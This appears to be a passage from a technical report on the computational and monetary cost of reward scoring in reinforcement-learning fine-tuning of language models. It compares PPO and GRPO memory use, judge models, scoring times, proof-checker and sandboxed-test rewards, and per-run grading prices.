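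Preference training with PPO keeps four language models on the graphics processors (GPUs). The policy generates the answers, a frozen reference copy of it supplies the probabilities for the Kullback–Leibler penalty, a value model predicts the reward, and a reward model scores the answers. GRPO removes the value model, and scoring with a rule removes the reward model. Together they leave only the policy and its reference copy, or only the policy if the penalty isn't used.

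A model that only reads and writes text usually takes two bytes per parameter. The weights therefore take 3.4 GB for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 16 GB for one with 8 billion, and 64 GB for one with 32 billion. The table adds up the weights for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Training setup | Models in memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model of 8 billion | Policy, reference copy, value model, reward model | 64 GB |
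| GRPO with a rule | Policy, reference copy | 32 GB |
| GRPO with an evaluator of 1.7 billion | Policy, reference copy, evaluator | 35 GB |
| GRPO with an evaluator of 8 billion | Policy, reference copy, evaluator | 48 GB |
| GRPO with an evaluator of 32 billion | Policy, reference copy, evaluator | 96 GB |

A model takes more memory during training than its weights alone. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter, usually at four bytes each, and the software also stores a gradient. If the gradient takes two bytes, this adds ten bytes per parameter, so the policy takes about 96 GB instead of 16 GB. A value model of the same size is also trained and takes another 96 GB, whereas a frozen evaluator of that size takes only 16 GB. By this count, GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter evaluator needs less memory (176 GB) than PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model (224 GB).

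A frozen evaluator also needs working memory. While it processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer uses about 0.15 MB per token. Thirty-two texts of 3,000 tokens fill about 14 GB, nearly as much as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. The software that samples the rollouts often keeps its own copy of the policy.

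A model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, such as Gemma 4 26B, reduces computation but not memory use. The software still has to load all 26 billion parameters, which takes 52 GB.

Few studies report the peak memory of their runs, so comparisons rely mostly on arithmetic like this. The hardware that papers list is a poor guide to memory use. Peng and colleagues ran their judge, QwQ-32B, on eight H800 GPUs with 80 GB each. The model's weights would fit on one, so they presumably used eight for speed.

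### One pass, a short verdict or a long trace

A language model reads a text in one *forward pass*, which handles all of its tokens together, but it needs another pass for every token it writes. A scalar reward model or a probe needs only that first pass. Generating a verdict takes several more, and a judge that reasons first may need thousands.

The screening test of 52 judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* shows how much the text a judge writes can cost. The table compares three of the judges, all set to low reasoning effort and grading up to three criteria per call.

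| Judge | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in dollars | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 216,963 | 3,314 | 0.031 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 224,485 | 589,832 | 0.803 | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 274,893 | 2,265 | 0.859 | 91.8% |

Qwen3.5 35B is an open model that, going by its full name, uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. It cost almost as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it wrote 260 times as much text. The extra reasoning brought no visible gain in agreement, though the test is too small to separate these three judges. Output lengths differed widely even though every judge was set to low effort, so a developer has to measure how much each one writes.

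A judge also has to process more text when it checks a rubric in pieces, because every call repeats the conversation and the answer. Software can avoid most of this repeated work by storing the results for the part of the prompt that the calls share. The researchers therefore placed the conversation before the criteria, so that only the criteria changed from one call to the next.

### How many judgments a step needs

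Peng and colleagues trained on 512 rollouts per step, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts. If each prompt had a rubric of 7.5 criteria on average, about as many as in Xie and colleagues' science data, a judge that checks one criterion at a time would return 3,840 verdicts per step and 3.84 million over 1,000 steps.

Comparing every pair of answers doesn't reduce the number of judgments. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so 32 prompts also require 3,840 judgments, each of which involves reading two answers.

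A language model can check several criteria in one call. In Peng and colleagues' data, the average instruction has 6.2 constraints, about 78% of which need a language model to check. Checking these one at a time would take nearly 2,500 calls per step. Using one call per rollout cuts that to 512, though this seems to require longer reasoning, which offsets part of the saving.

A rule can also reduce the number of model calls if the model checks only the answers that the rule rejects, as in *TinyV*. If the rule accepts 60% of the 512 rollouts, about 205 go to the model. The saving is smallest early in training and on hard problems, when the rule rejects nearly every answer.

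### Measured scoring times

Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B as a judge on eight H800s and waited about 180 seconds for the rewards of one batch, roughly 80% of the time of a training step. The 7-billion-parameter judge they distilled from it took about 120 seconds on a single H800. The wait shrank by only a third, but GPU time fell twelvefold, from 1,440 seconds per batch to 120. Per rollout, the large judge used about 2.8 GPU-seconds and the small one 0.23. The policy trained with the small judge scored up to five points lower in testing.

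Xie and colleagues timed the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and the 8-billion-parameter judge that generates verdicts, in runs that were otherwise identical.

| | Probe, 1.7 billion | Generated verdicts, 8 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring time up to step 800 | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Time per criterion in a validation pass | 0.08 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 15.8 |
| Length of the whole run up to step 800 | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

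The ratio of 10.7 reflects both the larger judge's size, which is 4.7 times as many parameters, and the time it takes to write its verdict. If scoring time grew in proportion to size, writing would account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. The two effects can't be separated with this comparison because it doesn't include a small judge that writes its verdict or a large one that doesn't.

The 25 hours of scoring fit into an 11-hour run because the total adds up the durations of all scoring calls, and many calls ran at the same time. The probe saved 22.65 hours of scoring but shortened the run by only 2 hours and 20 minutes. It also required GPT-4o labels for its 500 training answers, which cost about $2.43.

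The run produced 25,600 rollouts by step 800 (8 prompts with 4 answers each per step). At the same price per answer, GPT-4o could have scored them all in place of the probe for roughly 124 dollars. Cost alone would not have ruled out training directly with the reference evaluator on a run this small, though longer answers would cost more. At 512 rollouts per step, scoring 1,000 steps would cost about 2,500 dollars.

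### How much a faster scorer shortens a run

Speeding up the scorer shortens only the scoring part of a step. If scoring takes a share $f$ of the step and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole step becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

times as fast. Even a scorer that takes no time at all can't push this beyond $1/(1-f)$.

| Share of the step spent on scoring | Scorer twice as fast | Scorer ten times as fast | Scorer takes no time |
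|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Peng and colleagues' run with QwQ-32B belongs in the last row. If its 180 seconds of scoring are 80% of a step, the step takes 225 seconds and everything else takes 45. The small judge on one GPU cuts scoring to 120 seconds and the step to 165, making the step 1.36 times as fast as the original. If the small judge's work divided evenly among eight GPUs, scoring would take 15 seconds and the step 60, or 3.75 times as fast as the original.

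The formula also gives scoring's share of the run time from a measured speedup. Xie and colleagues' run became 1.26 times as fast when a smaller judge made scoring 10.7 times as fast, so waiting for the larger judge must have taken about 23% of the original run time. Eliminating the remaining scoring time would raise the total speedup only to about 1.30, so an even smaller judge would save little more time.

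These calculations assume that the rest of the step waits for scoring to finish. Many training systems instead score *asynchronously*: the policy generates the next batch while the scorer is still processing the last one. A step then takes only as long as the slower of the two activities. For Peng and colleagues' large judge, the step would fall from 225 seconds to 180 at best, because scoring alone takes 180 seconds. If scoring took 40 seconds and everything else 45, the step would fall from 85 seconds to 45, and scoring would no longer lengthen the run.

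Overlapping generation with scoring doesn't reduce the GPU time that scoring takes. It also means that the policy generates each batch before it has learned from the previous one, so the rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, and that the scorer has to stay loaded all the time. If a run alternates between generation and scoring, the two models can take turns on the same GPUs, which lowers peak memory but adds time for moving weights in and out.

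### Rules that are expensive to run

Matching a number with an answer key takes almost no time, but running a test suite or a proof checker can take far longer. A proof checker still verifies a finished proof quickly. When the policy has written its solution in ordinary language, obtaining a formal proof to check takes most of the time and computation.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems without answer keys, using the proof checker Lean to confirm answers. Their software translates the problem and a candidate answer into a formal statement, checks that the translation is faithful, and searches for a proof. Systems for translation and proof search are usually language models, so this kind of reward can need GPUs, as a judge does. A search may also reach its limit without settling whether the answer is correct.

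Chen and colleagues judged that verifying every distinct answer would take too much compute, so they check only the most common answer among each problem's eight rollouts. With 128 problems per step, this requires 128 verifications instead of up to 1,024. If the software finds a proof, every rollout with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.

When the search fails, the group has no checked answer, so the method falls back on a reward based on popularity. It gives the most common answer a small penalty and ranks the other answers by how often they occur. Suppose five rollouts answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and the search finds no proof of A. With the paper's settings, each A earns about −0.002, each B 0.108 and C −0.204. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −0.03 for A, +1.20 for B and −2.26 for C. The update therefore reinforces B, which is unverified, and hardly affects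 A. Giving the whole group zero reward would avoid this, but the group would then have no effect on training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the fallback produced better policies on average than zero rewards did. Averaged over nine tests, these policies did about as well as ones trained with answer keys.

Despite its expense, the Lean pipeline still makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. For a language model used as a judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. The pipeline's errors come mainly from the steps before the proof, such as a translation that changes the problem's meaning.

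Running code can also be slow. A unit-test runner has to start an isolated environment, called a sandbox, for each program so that faulty or malicious code can't damage anything, and then wait for the tests to finish. A program stuck in an endless loop uses the whole time limit. If a normal run takes 2 seconds and one program in ten hits a limit of 60 seconds, a batch of 512 programs takes about 4,000 seconds of processor time, about three quarters of it spent on the 51 programs that time out. On 64 processor cores, that is about a minute per training step. The tests can run on ordinary processors, so they don't compete with the policy for GPU memory, but the update still has to wait for them. Lowering the time limit makes scoring faster but may reject slow but correct programs.

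### What verdicts cost in money

Developers who use a provider's judge pay for every token it reads and writes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* measured this cost on ten health questions from each of two sets. The first three number columns in the table come from the paper, and the last multiplies the paper's prices by the roughly 96,000 rollouts of one training run.

| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens per answer | Dollars per 1,000 answers | Dollars per training run |
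|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | 133.20 | 12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | 99.70 | 9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | 0.77 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | 0.45 | 43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | 0.08 | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, partly because the two judges followed different procedures. As reference evaluators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 graded one criterion per call with medium reasoning effort, while the other three judges graded up to three per call with low effort. When Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same procedure as Gemma 4 26B, it used only 1.44 times as many tokens. In the screening test, where both followed the cheaper procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.43 and Gemma 4 26B cost $0.018, a ratio of about 80. The more careful procedure thus accounts for a factor of nearly four, and most of the remaining difference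 comes from the price per token.

Two of these prices are uncertain. The provider didn't report a price for Gemma 4 26B, so the researchers used a list price. For GPT oss 20B, they used the price one provider billed, which was about a third of the list price. Correcting either price would still leave a large gap with Claude Opus 4.6.

According to the paper, two inexpensive judges save 98.8% and 99.7% of the cost of grading with a reference evaluator. That cost is hypothetical, because no run used a reference evaluator as its reward. The percentages also cover only grading, so the saving on a whole run is smaller. Grading costs also change as the policy is trained. In the paper's finance and legal runs, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, and a judge has to read every token. A cost estimate based on the untrained policy's answers would have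 been too low.

Running a judge on one's own hardware gives a cost estimate that doesn't depend on providers' prices. Gemma 4 26B took about 0.51 seconds on one H100, Nvidia's counterpart to the H800, to grade a rollout, or roughly 14 hours for 96,000 rollouts. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour, that costs about 41 dollars, close to the 43 dollars in the table, so the list price seems realistic.

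Training the policy took about 24 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters, 18 at 4 billion and 12 at 1.7 billion. A judge that uses 14 GPU-hours would therefore increase GPU time by more than half for the largest policy and more than double it for the smallest, even though the judge costs less than 50 dollars per run.
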